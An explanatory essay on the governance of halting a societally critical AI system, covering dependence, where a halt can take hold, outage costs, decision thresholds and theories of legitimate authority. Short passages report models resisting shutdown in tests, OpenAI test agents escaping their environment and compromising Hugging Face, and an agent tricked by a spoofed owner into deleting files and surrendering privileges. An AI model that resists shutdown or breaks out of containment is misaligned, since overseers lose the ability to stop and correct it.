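# Who May Legitimately Halt an AI System That a Whole Society Depends On

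## What does it mean to depend on an AI system, and what does halting one involve?

The question of who may halt an AI system that a whole society depends on belongs to AI governance, the study of how laws, companies and public bodies direct and restrain artificial intelligence. A halt is any deliberate interruption of a running AI service, from slowing it down to switching it off for everyone. The question is hard because leaving a faulty system running can do great harm, and so can stopping it suddenly, which may cut people off from services they cannot do without for long.

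Suppose one AI system clears a country's payments, routes its freight and balances its power grid. The developer, a foreign company, built the model and runs it on servers rented from a cloud provider. The deployers are the payments operator, the ports and the grid operator. Each connects to the model through its own software, and over ten years each has let go most of the staff who did the work by hand. The grid operator's engineers now notice that the system has begun loading transmission lines increasingly close to their limits, and nobody can work out why. Leaving it running may cause a blackout, but if the developer switches it off, wages go unpaid, trucks stand still and the grid loses the system that balances it.

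The case is hypothetical because no society yet depends on a single AI system to anything like this degree. Evidence about the effects of halting such a system comes partly from smaller AI deployments and partly from older technologies such as railways and chemical plants.

### Use, dependence and single points of failure

An organisation depends on an AI system when it cannot keep up an essential service for long without that system. A bank that drafts its marketing letters with a language model uses the model but does not depend on it, since employees could immediately take over the writing. The payments operator in the scenario depends on its system because hardly anyone remains who could clear the payments another way.

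A single point of failure is a component whose loss brings down a whole service because nothing can replace it. A society can depend on a service that has no single point of failure. Cities depend on electricity, for example, but a city with several power stations and spare lines may still have power after losing any one station.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators that help distinguish criticality (how much an essential function relies on a service), concentration (how few firms supply it) and substitutability (how easily a user could switch). A supplier's large market share establishes only concentration, while dependence also requires that the service be critical and hard to replace. The Board found little evidence that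 authorities were examining substitutability in any depth.

The fullest figures come from finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on answers from 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators across 151 jurisdictions. Among the financial firms, 76% used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic, and the three largest cloud providers served more than 80%. The model shares add up to well over 100%, so many firms have more than one supplier, but that doesn't prove they could quickly move their work from one to another.

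A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at British financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that a third of all AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The measures differ, so the three figures together do not show a trend. The 53% figure matters most here because it covers the systems that firms would find hardest to do without.

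None of this amounts to full dependence. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board still saw what appeared to be limited use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in critical functions. By the autumn of 2026 nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks were using it, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said that most of these uses involved limited autonomy, but that AI agents, which pursue a goal with little human direction, were starting to take on more discretion.

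Reliance in freight and in most of government is much less well documented. Financial regulators are a partial exception. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 48% of them used OpenAI's models, while 24% used no foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on). An authority deciding whether to halt a system may therefore be one of its customers, or may have no working experience of such systems. Few regulators collected data on how far the firms they supervise depend on outside AI suppliers, and nearly half had no plans to begin within two years.

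*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes how many firms, each making a reasonable choice of supplier, together create a dependency that none of them can see or remedy alone. Research by the European Central Bank, which EconoTimes covered in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), found that institutions using the same technology could face shared risks even when they used it for different tasks. A halt at the supplier could stop one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud checks at the same time.

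### From throttling to full shutdown

The mildest halt is throttling, which slows a system down. In the scenario, the developer might cap the number of grid commands per minute so that engineers could check each one. A somewhat stronger measure is to suspend particular accounts, so the grid operator loses access while payments and freight continue. The developer or a deployer may instead disable one capability, so that the system still forecasts electricity demand but can no longer send orders to power stations.

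A rollback, or return to an earlier version, makes sense when an update introduced the fault. It does not help if the earlier version had the same fault, and that version may no longer work with software that deployers have since written around the new one. A full shutdown goes further by stopping inference (the running of the trained model), so nobody can use the system.

Restrictions on training are a separate matter. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once a dangerous system has been trained, governance has to concentrate on inference. A ban on training new models would do nothing about the overloaded transmission lines.

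Measures gentler than a full halt are available only if someone has built them beforehand. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as the law professor Oren Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had replaced the total withdrawal with a narrower restriction, a classifier (a program that screens requests) trained to block the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards.

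### Where a halt takes hold

A model by itself only produces output. When it "sends" a payment order, it outputs a request, and a separate program with access to the bank's systems carries out the request. That program is ordinary software, and people can stop it, for example, by revoking its passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection. Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, so a dependable halt has to rest on controls that the model cannot alter.

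Perez lists six points at which someone can interrupt an AI agent. Different parties control them, and each leaves something running.

| Point of intervention | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry or find another route |
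| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud provider | The same program, restarted on another server |
| The servers that run the model | Developer | The program, with requests to other services still pending |
| The computer chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern only their purchase |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the records that investigators need |

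In the scenario, the developer could stop the model from producing anything new, but commands the model had sent a minute earlier would still be waiting in the grid operator's software, and power stations would carry them out. The grid operator could cut its own connection, but the model would still run payments and freight, where it may be faulty in the same way. The cloud provider could shut down one set of servers, but the developer could restart the model on another if it disagreed with the decision. None of these halts would reverse a payment that has gone through or recall a train that has left.

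One way to halt an AI system is to restrict the chips, since everything else runs on them. Barnett and colleagues judged that governments face no technological hurdle in monitoring or restricting chip use at the level of whole data centres, but that controls inside the chips themselves lack even working prototypes. Restricting a whole data centre may also disrupt thousands of customers who had no part in the trouble.

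Connected services can sometimes act when nobody else does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect itself but could not have halted the agents' activity elsewhere, because it did not know whose they were. The episode also exposed a point missing from the list of six, the channel the agents had used to communicate with one another.

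Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious defect and add duplicate servers, backup power and automatic recovery to remove it. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this redundancy also makes a system harder to switch off, because whoever wants to stop it must find every copy and act on each. A society that depends on an AI system will want it to survive accidents, and many of the same measures will also help it survive a hasty or incomplete attempt to stop it.

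### Ability, authority and legitimacy

The ability to stop a system depends on passwords, switches and physical access. Stop authority is the recognised right to order a halt. Legitimacy is what gives the people affected good reason to accept a decision, even if they disagree with it. A person or institution often has some of these without the others.

Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and then gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The stranger was able to halt the agent but had no authority to do so. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department issued the order, but only Anthropic could carry it out.

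Anthropic complied with the order but continued to dispute it. It argued that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some of these objections to the order's legitimacy would have remained even if a court had found it lawful. The order's lawfulness was also difficult to check, because the government published neither the order nor its legal basis.

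Perez divides the problem of stopping into four questions, which apply to any machine:

1. What can be stopped, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
3. What evidence is enough?
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a halt?

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. It has a red button, anyone present may press it, the danger is obvious, and nobody needs training to recognise it. These clear answers make a timely halt possible, but they do not guarantee that anyone will act. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later.

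For an AI agent, the answers involve different parties. The developer, deployer and cloud provider can each stop part of the system. The company whose product is under suspicion holds most of the evidence, which a capable system might corrupt. Perez considers the fourth question central to the June dispute, since the government and the company disagreed about who should have the last word on the model's safety. The parties are similarly divided in the winter morning case. The grid engineers can see the overloaded lines, the developer can see the model's internal records, and the payments operator sees a service that is working perfectly and has good reason to object to a halt.

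### Authority that nobody can afford to use

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that dependence on an AI system can make stopping it too disruptive, even when legal authority and physical access remain intact. For example, a minister may have the statutory power to order a halt and a working switch, but not dare to use them.

As a society comes to depend more on an AI system, it takes stronger evidence of a fault to justify halting it. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerously faulty, H the harm it would then do if it kept running, and C the harm done by halting it. If a halt would prevent all of H, it is worth ordering when p is greater than C/H. Suppose H is 100 units. While few services use the system, a halt might do 5 units of harm, so it is worth ordering if the chance of a dangerous fault is above 5%. If a halt would do 60 units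 of harm ten years later, the same minister with the same legal power must be more than 60% sure. Once C reaches H, a halt is not worth ordering even if the fault is certain.

The threshold is even higher in practice, because a halt rarely prevents all the harm. If it averts only four fifths of it because some commands are already queued, the minister in the second case needs to be more than 75% sure. Engineers who have just noticed something odd will seldom be that confident, and by the time they are, much of the harm may have happened.

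The losses from a halt fall on particular people, though the calculation treats society as one person weighing one set of losses. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that anyone who would lose a livelihood or a comfort has a reason to oppose the halt, which makes it unclear who the "we" in "we can unplug it" is. This opposition grows with every new deployer, even though nobody has decided to make the system impossible to stop. A port can reduce C, the loss from a halt, by regularly practising a manual procedure, and the minister then needs less certainty before ordering one.

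## What would a sudden halt cost?

A minister can weigh a halt against the harm it would do only if somebody has estimated that harm. The best evidence comes from older systems that stopped by accident. Five outages between 2022 and 2026 interrupted phones, office computers, electricity, cloud services and flights on a national scale or larger. As far as investigators have established, AI caused none of them.

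### Five outages

Rogers runs one of Canada's main phone and internet networks. Early on 8 July 2022, staff tidying up router settings deleted a filter that had kept excess routing data out of the network's core. The core routers crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and 9-1-1 emergency calls and Interac, which handles Canada's debit payments, also failed. Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), partly because they could reach their equipment and one another only through the failed network. Rogers had to send technicians to the routers and deliver SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites.

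On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows, as Reuters' *Fortune 500 firms to see $5.4 billion in CrowdStrike losses* (2024) describes. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and the disruption lasted for days. It affected one in four of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that these included every airline on the list and about three quarters of the top banks and health care organisations.

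Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply on 28 April 2025, in a cascade of failures that took about 90 seconds. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's finding that many factors combined to cause the blackout, including poor voltage control and power stations that disconnected automatically.

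In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, left programs unable to find the address of a database service in Virginia. Other services in the region relied on that database and failed too. Banks, payment apps and government websites in several countries had trouble for about fifteen hours.

The fifth case was partly a deliberate halt. On 13 November 2026, radar and radio links in the US air traffic control system began to drop out, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the more than 3,000 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The transport secretary said that a contractor's new router had flooded older equipment with data. The parent company of the router's manufacturer disputed this. He also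 said that the FAA's new AI system was not connected to the failure (ABC News, 2026). Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages in the same week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and that Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

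The people who estimated the losses had different reasons for doing so. Parametrix, which published *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), sells outage insurance, and CyberCube models cyber losses for insurers. NetBlocks monitors internet access, and CEOE represents Spanish employers. *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (Vasile, 2026) reports figures from the investment firm Bernstein, and WHMI's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* reports figures from the consultancy Anderson Economic Group.

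| Outage | Length | Estimated loss | Who estimated it | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 2022 | 26 hours | C$142 million | NetBlocks | Canadian economic output |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Up to several days | $5.4 billion | Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, without Microsoft |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 12 to 16 hours | €1.6 billion | CEOE | Spanish economic output |
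| AWS, 2025 | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million | CyberCube | Insured losses |
| US ground stop, 2026 | Over 4 hours, then days of backlog | $345 million for the four largest airlines, perhaps over $500 million for all | Bernstein | Airlines' earnings |
| US ground stop, 2026 | The same | Over $1.9 billion | Anderson Economic Group | Passengers' time and expenses |

The outages cannot be ranked by these figures, because each figure measures something different. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike losses. If insurance covered a similar share of the AWS losses, the full cost was five to ten times CyberCube's figure. The table supports only a rough estimate that stopping one important service for about a day costs hundreds of millions to several billion dollars.

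A halt that cut off payments, freight and power at once would probably do more harm than three separate outages combined. During the Rogers outage, Canadians who could not pay by card could still drive to a bank for cash because the bank had electricity.

### Why a long halt costs more per day

In the first hours after a service stops, people live on reserves. Shops sell what is on the shelves, households spend the cash they have, hospitals run generators, and employees work late to do the system's tasks by hand. These reserves run out at different times, and losses accumulate as each one does.

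Suppose, with invented figures, that halting a country's payment system costs $1 billion a day from the start because trade slows. After two days shops can no longer pay their suppliers, which adds $3 billion a day. After five days employers can no longer pay wages, which adds another $6 billion a day. A two-day halt then costs $2 billion, a five-day halt $14 billion and a ten-day halt $64 billion. The ten-day halt lasts five times as long as the two-day halt and costs 32 times as much. In general, if a reserve lasts *b* days and running out of it costs *d* per day, a halt of *t* days costs the sum of *d* × (*t* − *b*) over all the reserves that have run out by then, with *b* = 0 for costs that start immediately.

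Reserves also depend on one another. A hospital's generator needs diesel, the diesel comes by truck, and the haulage company wants to be paid. Fear can empty a reserve early: the November 2026 outages set off a spree of panic-buying, according to Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

Restarting takes time as well. An aircraft that misses its morning flight is in the wrong city for the next one, and so is its crew. The ground stop on Friday lasted a little over four hours, but airlines cancelled nearly 10,000 flights that day, and the total had reached 20,000 by Monday.

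None of the five outages lasted long enough to exhaust a country's food or cash, so the steepest part of this curve is an inference. Part of the loss in a short outage is only a delay, because a customer who cannot buy a coat on Tuesday may buy it on Thursday. Over several months, the daily loss would also fall as firms found other suppliers and trained people to do the work again. The dangerous period is probably after the reserves run out and before the substitutes are ready.

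### What accidents cannot show

After an accidental outage, everybody wants the service back at once, and engineers restore the system as it was once they have found the fault. After a deliberate halt, somebody must first decide that the system is safe to restart, which may take weeks or never happen. Worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 took nineteen days to return after the US order of June 2026. A port that expects its system back tonight can send its clerks home. Without a restart date, it must decide whether to hire more clerks, turn ships away or break contracts, and it may pay for all of this only to find the system running again the next morning.

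The authority that orders a halt therefore doesn't know what it will cost. It may know only the cost per day.

A deliberate halt can also do less harm than an accidental one of the same length, because someone chooses when it happens. The FAA let aircraft land before it closed the airspace. A payments operator that had to stop could warn banks to stock their cash machines, then shut down on a Sunday night after the day's transfers had cleared.

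However, substitutes for a halted AI system may be harder to find. When one company's network fails by accident, its competitors usually keep working. If an authority halts an AI model because of a flaw in how its developer trained it, other models trained in a similar way also come under suspicion, and deployers may have nothing they trust to switch to. Parametrix warned insurers not to model future cloud failures on the CrowdStrike case alone, and halting an AI system would resemble that case even less than another cloud failure would.

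### When a halt is worth its cost

The minister's earlier rule, to halt when the expected harm avoided exceeds the harm done, applies to these costs too. Let *p* be the chance that continued running causes a loss *L*, let *s* be the chance that a halt prevents that loss, and let *H* now stand for the cost of the halt itself, which was *C* before. Halting is the cheaper choice when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *H*,

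or, put as a threshold for the probability, when *p* is greater than *H* / (*s* × *L*).

The following figures are invented. A faulty system could cause a loss of $200 billion, a halt would certainly prevent it (so *s* = 1), and the halt would cost $6 billion. The threshold is 6/200, or 3%. If the deployers have a fallback, such as an older program that takes over the most urgent work, the halt might cost only $1.8 billion, and the threshold drops to 0.9%. If the halt has only an even chance of working, both thresholds double.

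The same calculation applies to a choice between a full shutdown and a milder halt. Suppose that throttling the system costs $0.5 billion and has a 60% chance of preventing the loss. When *p* is 5%, the full shutdown prevents $10 billion in expected losses and costs $6 billion, a net gain of $4 billion. Throttling prevents $6 billion in expected losses and costs $0.5 billion, a net gain of $5.5 billion, so it is the better choice even though it prevents less of the expected loss. When *p* is above about 7%, the full shutdown has the larger net gain.

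A low threshold means many false alarms. If an authority halts the system whenever the probability of danger reaches 3%, about 97 in 100 halts made right at that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary. Each halt was sensible when the authority ordered it, but the public will see $6 billion spent on a danger that never appeared. After two or three such halts, deployers may start to resist further ones.

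### Unknown probabilities and unequal losses

The formula needs a value for *p*, but nobody has a record from which to calculate one for a new kind of failure. One way to estimate it is to break the path to disaster into steps. Engineers might put the chance of a real fault at 50%, the chance that it spreads beyond the grid at 20%, and the chance that no safeguard catches it at 30%. The product of these invented figures is 3%. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, because proof of an initial failure does not establish the whole path to catastrophe. They also warn that failures may be correlated when institutions share the same models. If one cause can both produce the fault and disable the safeguard, 30% is too low for the last step, and so the 3% estimate is too low.

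A good record can also mislead. Rogers first rated its network upgrade as high-risk. After the early phases went well, the company's risk-scoring program lowered the rating, so staff could make the change that caused the outage without laboratory tests or senior approval. Xona Partners found that this went against industry norms. The earlier successes were weak evidence that a different kind of change would be safe.

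When experts can say only that *p* lies between 0.1% and 10%, the range includes the threshold, so the formula gives no answer. Decision theorists sometimes recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. In the example, wrongly halting wastes $6 billion, while wrongly running on costs $194 billion more than a halt would have. Because the regret rule ignores probability, it would always require a halt, even on a rumour, and an authority that followed it could never leave an important system running. A halt must therefore require some minimum of evidence, and how much is a matter of judgement.

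Estimates of financial losses leave out deaths and other harm to people. CrowdStrike's outage cost large health care companies $1.94 billion, according to Parametrix figures in CIO Dive, but that figure excludes harm to patients whose treatment was delayed. Estimates of the output lost in a blackout also exclude deaths. In Galicia, three members of one family died in April 2025, apparently from the fumes of a generator they were running because the power was off.

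Governments put a money value on lives when they plan roads and safety rules. The US Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million for each death prevented. At that value, a mid-air collision that killed 300 people would be a loss of about $4 billion. The ground stop cost airlines and passengers about $2.4 billion, adding the higher Bernstein figure to Anderson's. A halt would then be justified only if the chance of a collision were above 60%, so the FAA should have kept aircraft flying at a 50% chance, which nobody would accept.

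Part of the error is in *H*, which should include only the losses the order added. Many of those flights would have been late or cancelled anyway, because controllers with failing radar and radios could not have handled normal traffic. The rest of the error is in *L*, because passengers trust the authorities not to gamble with their lives, and $13 million per person does not include the loss of that trust.

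Expected values also count one loss of $200 billion the same as a hundred losses of $2 billion. A country can recover from each smaller loss and learn from it, but it may never recover from the large one. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish disasters after which a society can rebuild from those after which it cannot. A cautious authority would accept a lower threshold for the second kind than the formula gives.

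Finally, the total combines losses that fall on different people. In the ground stop, passengers lost almost four times as much as the airlines did, and at least $240 million of the passengers' losses fell on people who gave up their trips. A halt may be worth its cost to the country as a whole and still ruin a small haulage company that had no part in the fault. Whether someone should compensate that company is a question of legitimacy, and it is easy to overlook when the company's loss is hidden in a total.

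### Waiting for better evidence

So far the choice has been to halt now or never, but the authority can usually also wait a day while engineers investigate. Let *q* be the chance that, during that day, a faulty system does its damage or becomes impossible to stop. Suppose the earlier invented figures still apply, *p* is 5%, and the engineers will know for certain by the end of the day whether the system is faulty.

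Halting at once costs $6 billion, and never halting has an expected cost of $10 billion. If *q* is 2%, waiting has an expected cost of about $0.5 billion, because 95% of the time the engineers find nothing wrong and no halt is needed. Waiting remains the cheapest choice until *q* reaches about 59%.

This result depends heavily on the engineers finding the answer. If they learn nothing that day and the authority then halts anyway, waiting costs about $6.2 billion, more than halting at once. Rogers's engineers took 14 hours to find the cause of a fault that had already happened, and they misdiagnosed it at first. Three days after the ground stop, the transport secretary and the parent company of the router's manufacturer were still giving conflicting accounts of the router's role. The FAA had not waited for an explanation, because it knew that controllers were losing contact with aircraft,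 which was enough to show that flying was unsafe.

Waiting can also become a habit. If a faulty system has a 2% chance each day of doing its damage or slipping out of reach, an authority can use the same calculation every morning to justify waiting one more day. Over thirty days, that chance rises to about 45%. An authority that decides to wait should therefore set a date at the start, and decide then on the evidence it has.

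Sometimes there is no time to wait. The Iberian cascade was over in about a minute and a half, before officials could have met to discuss it. In slower cases, the opportunity to halt a system may fade without visible damage, because a halt does more harm as society comes to depend more on the system.

A mild halt can give the investigation more time. Suppose *q* is 30%, so waiting a day has an expected cost of about $3.2 billion. If throttling the system for that day costs $0.3 billion and lowers *q* to 5%, the expected total cost falls to about $1.1 billion. The grid engineers could then check each command before it reached a power station, while wage payments and freight continued more slowly than usual.

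## What makes a decision to halt legitimate?

A calculation can show that a halt would do more good than harm, but not who has the right to order it. The owner of a small haulage company that goes bankrupt may accept every figure and still ask why a grid engineer, a foreign developer or a minister got to decide. Political philosophers have asked the same question about states for centuries, and much of what they say also applies to halting an AI system.

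### Accepted and acceptable power

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimate" to describe a regime whose people believed in its authority, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. Most philosophers use the word for a standard that a regime can fail even when everybody believes in its authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes authority that is merely effective from authority that holds a right to rule.

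Suppose the developer in the earlier scenario switches its system off and announces that it has found a dangerous fault. Its customers believe this and accept the halt. If the developer was really pressuring a government in a contract dispute, they had no good reason to accept it. The public can also resent a halt that was well founded but turned out to be unnecessary. Later approval is therefore poor evidence that a halt was legitimate in the philosophers' sense.

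Whether people believe a halt is legitimate still matters in practice, because a halt needs help from ports, banks and cloud providers, and a port manager who thinks the order baseless may find a way to reconnect. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that an institution may be unable to do its work unless the people it addresses regard its rules as binding. They also separate legitimacy from justice, because people disagree so deeply about what is just that no institution would get support if it first had to be fully just. A port manager who thinks a legitimate halt is mistaken should comply and appeal.

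### Consent

John Locke held in 1690 that nobody can be subjected to another's political power without consent. This view seems easy to apply to halting an AI system, because deployers sign contracts. If the payments operator agreed to a clause letting the developer suspend the service, the developer has the operator's permission. The grid engineer's permission comes from an employment contract and covers only the grid operator's own connection. The government has at most the consent of its own residents.

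But the worker whose wages fail to arrive signed nothing. If every bank uses the same system, it is also hard to believe that she accepted the risk of a halt by banking with a deployer, in the way that Locke's followers sometimes say people tacitly consent to a state by living in it. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that weak countries hardly join the World Trade Organization (WTO) voluntarily, because staying out would harm them so much. The grid operator is in the same position once it has let its staff go. Consent therefore gives less support to a halt the more people depend on the system.

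Immanuel Kant asked instead whether everyone could have consented. People who did not know whether they would be running the port or living through the blackout might well agree that somebody should be able to stop a system that is overloading the grid. The philosopher John Simmons objects that such arguments can justify having a state without giving any particular state the right to rule. By the same reasoning, they support giving somebody the authority to stop the system but do not establish whether that should be the engineer, the developer or the government.

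### Democratic authorisation

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that laws bind citizens only if the citizens take an active part in justifying them. Modern versions of the idea require a process in which everyone concerned can take part as an equal. On this view, an elected government has by far the strongest claim to halt the system, if it acts under a law the legislature has passed. The developer's directors answer to shareholders and the engineer answers to an employer, so neither has the authority to halt the system, even if they are right that it should be halted. A legislature could still pass a statute giving either of them that power, and an engineer who used it would then have democratic backing.

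That backing weakens with each step of delegation. Voters choose a legislature, the legislature passes a broad statute, and a department uses the statute to write an order that few voters will read. Buchanan and Keohane say that at some point the popular will has only nominal influence on how officials use power. The June 2026 order is close to that point because, although the Commerce Department answered to an elected president, it never published the order's legal basis.

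Philosophers also disagree about whether a fair process is enough to make a decision legitimate, or whether the decision must be good as well. A fair vote could still produce a bad decision, because most voters cannot judge whether a transmission line is overloaded. A majority might also favour a halt that mainly harms a minority, such as people who live far from a bank and cannot easily get cash.

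### Knowing better

Joseph Raz based authority on its usefulness to the people under it. His central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that a person has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. The port manager already has reason to avoid a blackout and to keep ships moving. If a national control room can judge better than she can when to disconnect, it has authority over her in that decision.

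Raz adds that she should treat the control room's directive as replacing her own weighing of the reasons, rather than as one more reason to weigh. To see why, suppose she decides correctly about whether to disconnect 60% of the time, and the control room 85%. If she always follows the control room, she is right 85% of the time. If she follows it only when she agrees, she is acting on her own judgement and is right 60% of the time.

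On this account, the engineer has authority on questions about the transmission lines, the developer on questions about the model, and the government perhaps on the combined effects of stopping payments, freight and power. None of them has authority over the whole decision to halt unless they can gather what the others know, so a minister who ignores the engineers lacks that authority in Raz's sense.

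Competence alone doesn't seem enough to give anyone a right to rule, though. A rival company's chief scientist may understand the fault better than anybody, but hardly anyone would let her switch off a competitor's product. Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz separates the people who make binding decisions from the people who must obey them, while in a democracy they are largely the same people. He adds that being outvoted by equals is different from taking orders from an expert. Raz's test is also hard to apply in a dispute. A hospital that used Anthropic's model in June 2026 could not find out whether the company or the government was the better judge of the model's safety.

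### Deciding for people who never elected you

Buchanan and Keohane propose a way around that difficulty. They write about bodies such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations Security Council, which make decisions for people in many countries but answer to no single electorate. A developer with customers worldwide is in a similar position, and so is a government that orders the developer to halt its system.

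In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions", Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane presume that a legitimate global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. They argue that the consent of states in general is not enough, since a dictatorship has no legitimacy to pass on, and they don't require worldwide democracy, because no worldwide public exists to practise it. They add three criteria. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights; it must do better than any feasible alternative; and it must have integrity, which means keeping to its own procedures and goals. On integrity, they cite evidence that the IMF in the 1990s relaxed its lending rules for countries with powerful patrons. A regulator would also fail the integrity criterion if it halted a small developer's model but spared a large developer's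 model with the same fault.

Buchanan and Keohane give great weight to openness because outsiders often cannot tell whether a body meets these criteria, but can usually tell whether it answers questions. A body must explain its more controversial decisions in public, in time for critics to respond, and it must let outsiders challenge the terms on which it is held to account. If it persistently withholds the information outsiders need, that alone creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. Accountability to the wrong people does not make a body legitimate. The World Bank has long been accountable to its largest donors, and an AI developer may be just as strictly accountable to its investors.

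A lone engineer can hardly meet standards written for institutions, but the grid operator can write a halt procedure that meets them. The developer can meet some of them by publishing its criteria for a halt and following them even when that costs it revenue. The unpublished order of June 2026 counts heavily against the government, although a single secret order is not yet a persistent refusal. The weakness of this approach is that it judges a body by its record, and whoever first halts a nationwide AI system will have no record of such halts.

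### Power that leaves nothing to obey

A developer that shuts down its servers gives its customers no order that they could refuse. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, still counts this as power. On his account, one person has power over another by being able to affect the other's interests, options or beliefs, and computing systems often work by removing options.

Lazar measures such power by its degree (how much it can do to someone), its scope (how much of a life it touches) and its concentration (how many people one holder can affect). Capping the number of grid commands is low on all three. A full shutdown of a system that runs payments, freight and power is high on all three, whoever orders it, so it should need much stronger justification. A developer who can stop every deployer at once holds more power than a grid engineer who disconnects one operator, and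 a government that can give orders to several developers holds more than any one of them.

The system may hold power as well. Lazar suggests that something very probably has power over people if it can affect them substantially, could have acted otherwise, and is not under anyone's effective control. A system that balances the grid faster than anybody can follow, and that nobody can stop, would fit this description. Since people cannot vote such a system out, this is a reason to make sure that some person can halt it, but it does not settle who that person should be.

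Lazar's *Lecture I*, also from 2024, sets three conditions for governing through algorithms: the ends must be justified, the procedures must be legitimate, and whoever governs must have the authority to do so. An engineer who shuts the system down to prevent a blackout has a justified end but may lack both a legitimate procedure and authority. The developer may have a contract and an internal procedure, but its ends may be mixed because it also has a reputation to protect. The government has the strongest claim to authority but may still use a bad procedure. Good intentions do not make up for lacking the authority to decide, unless the danger is so great that nobody needs it.

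### Necessity and the fires

Under the legal exception called necessity, danger can excuse an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Some of the clearest cases concern burning cities, where stopping a fire meant destroying the houses in its path.

The Great Fire of London started in a baker's shop early on 2 September 1666. The Earl of Clarendon, whose account Wilkinson reprints in *Londina Illustrata*, writes that on the first night men pressed the Lord Mayor, Sir Thomas Bludworth, to pull down the nearest houses. He answered that he "durst not do it without the consent of the owners". Later that day, as the diarist Samuel Pepys records in *Sunday 2 September 1666*, the King sent word to the mayor to spare no houses. The mayor replied that people would not obey him. By Clarendon's estimate, more than two thirds of the city burned.

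The story later became a lesson about lawsuits. In *Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788), Chief Justice McKean of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania cited Clarendon for the claim that the mayor, fearing liability for trespass, had refused to pull down forty wooden houses or to move the belongings of lawyers who were away from the Temple. In Clarendon's account, the mayor does not mention liability. Some gentlemen of the Inner Temple refused to touch the absent men's goods, because the law forbade breaking into a room. The mayor did have reason to worry about money, since without the King's authority he would have had to pay for the rebuilding himself. But Clarendon also describes him as frightened and unsure how to use the authority he had, so fear of liability was probably only part of the explanation.

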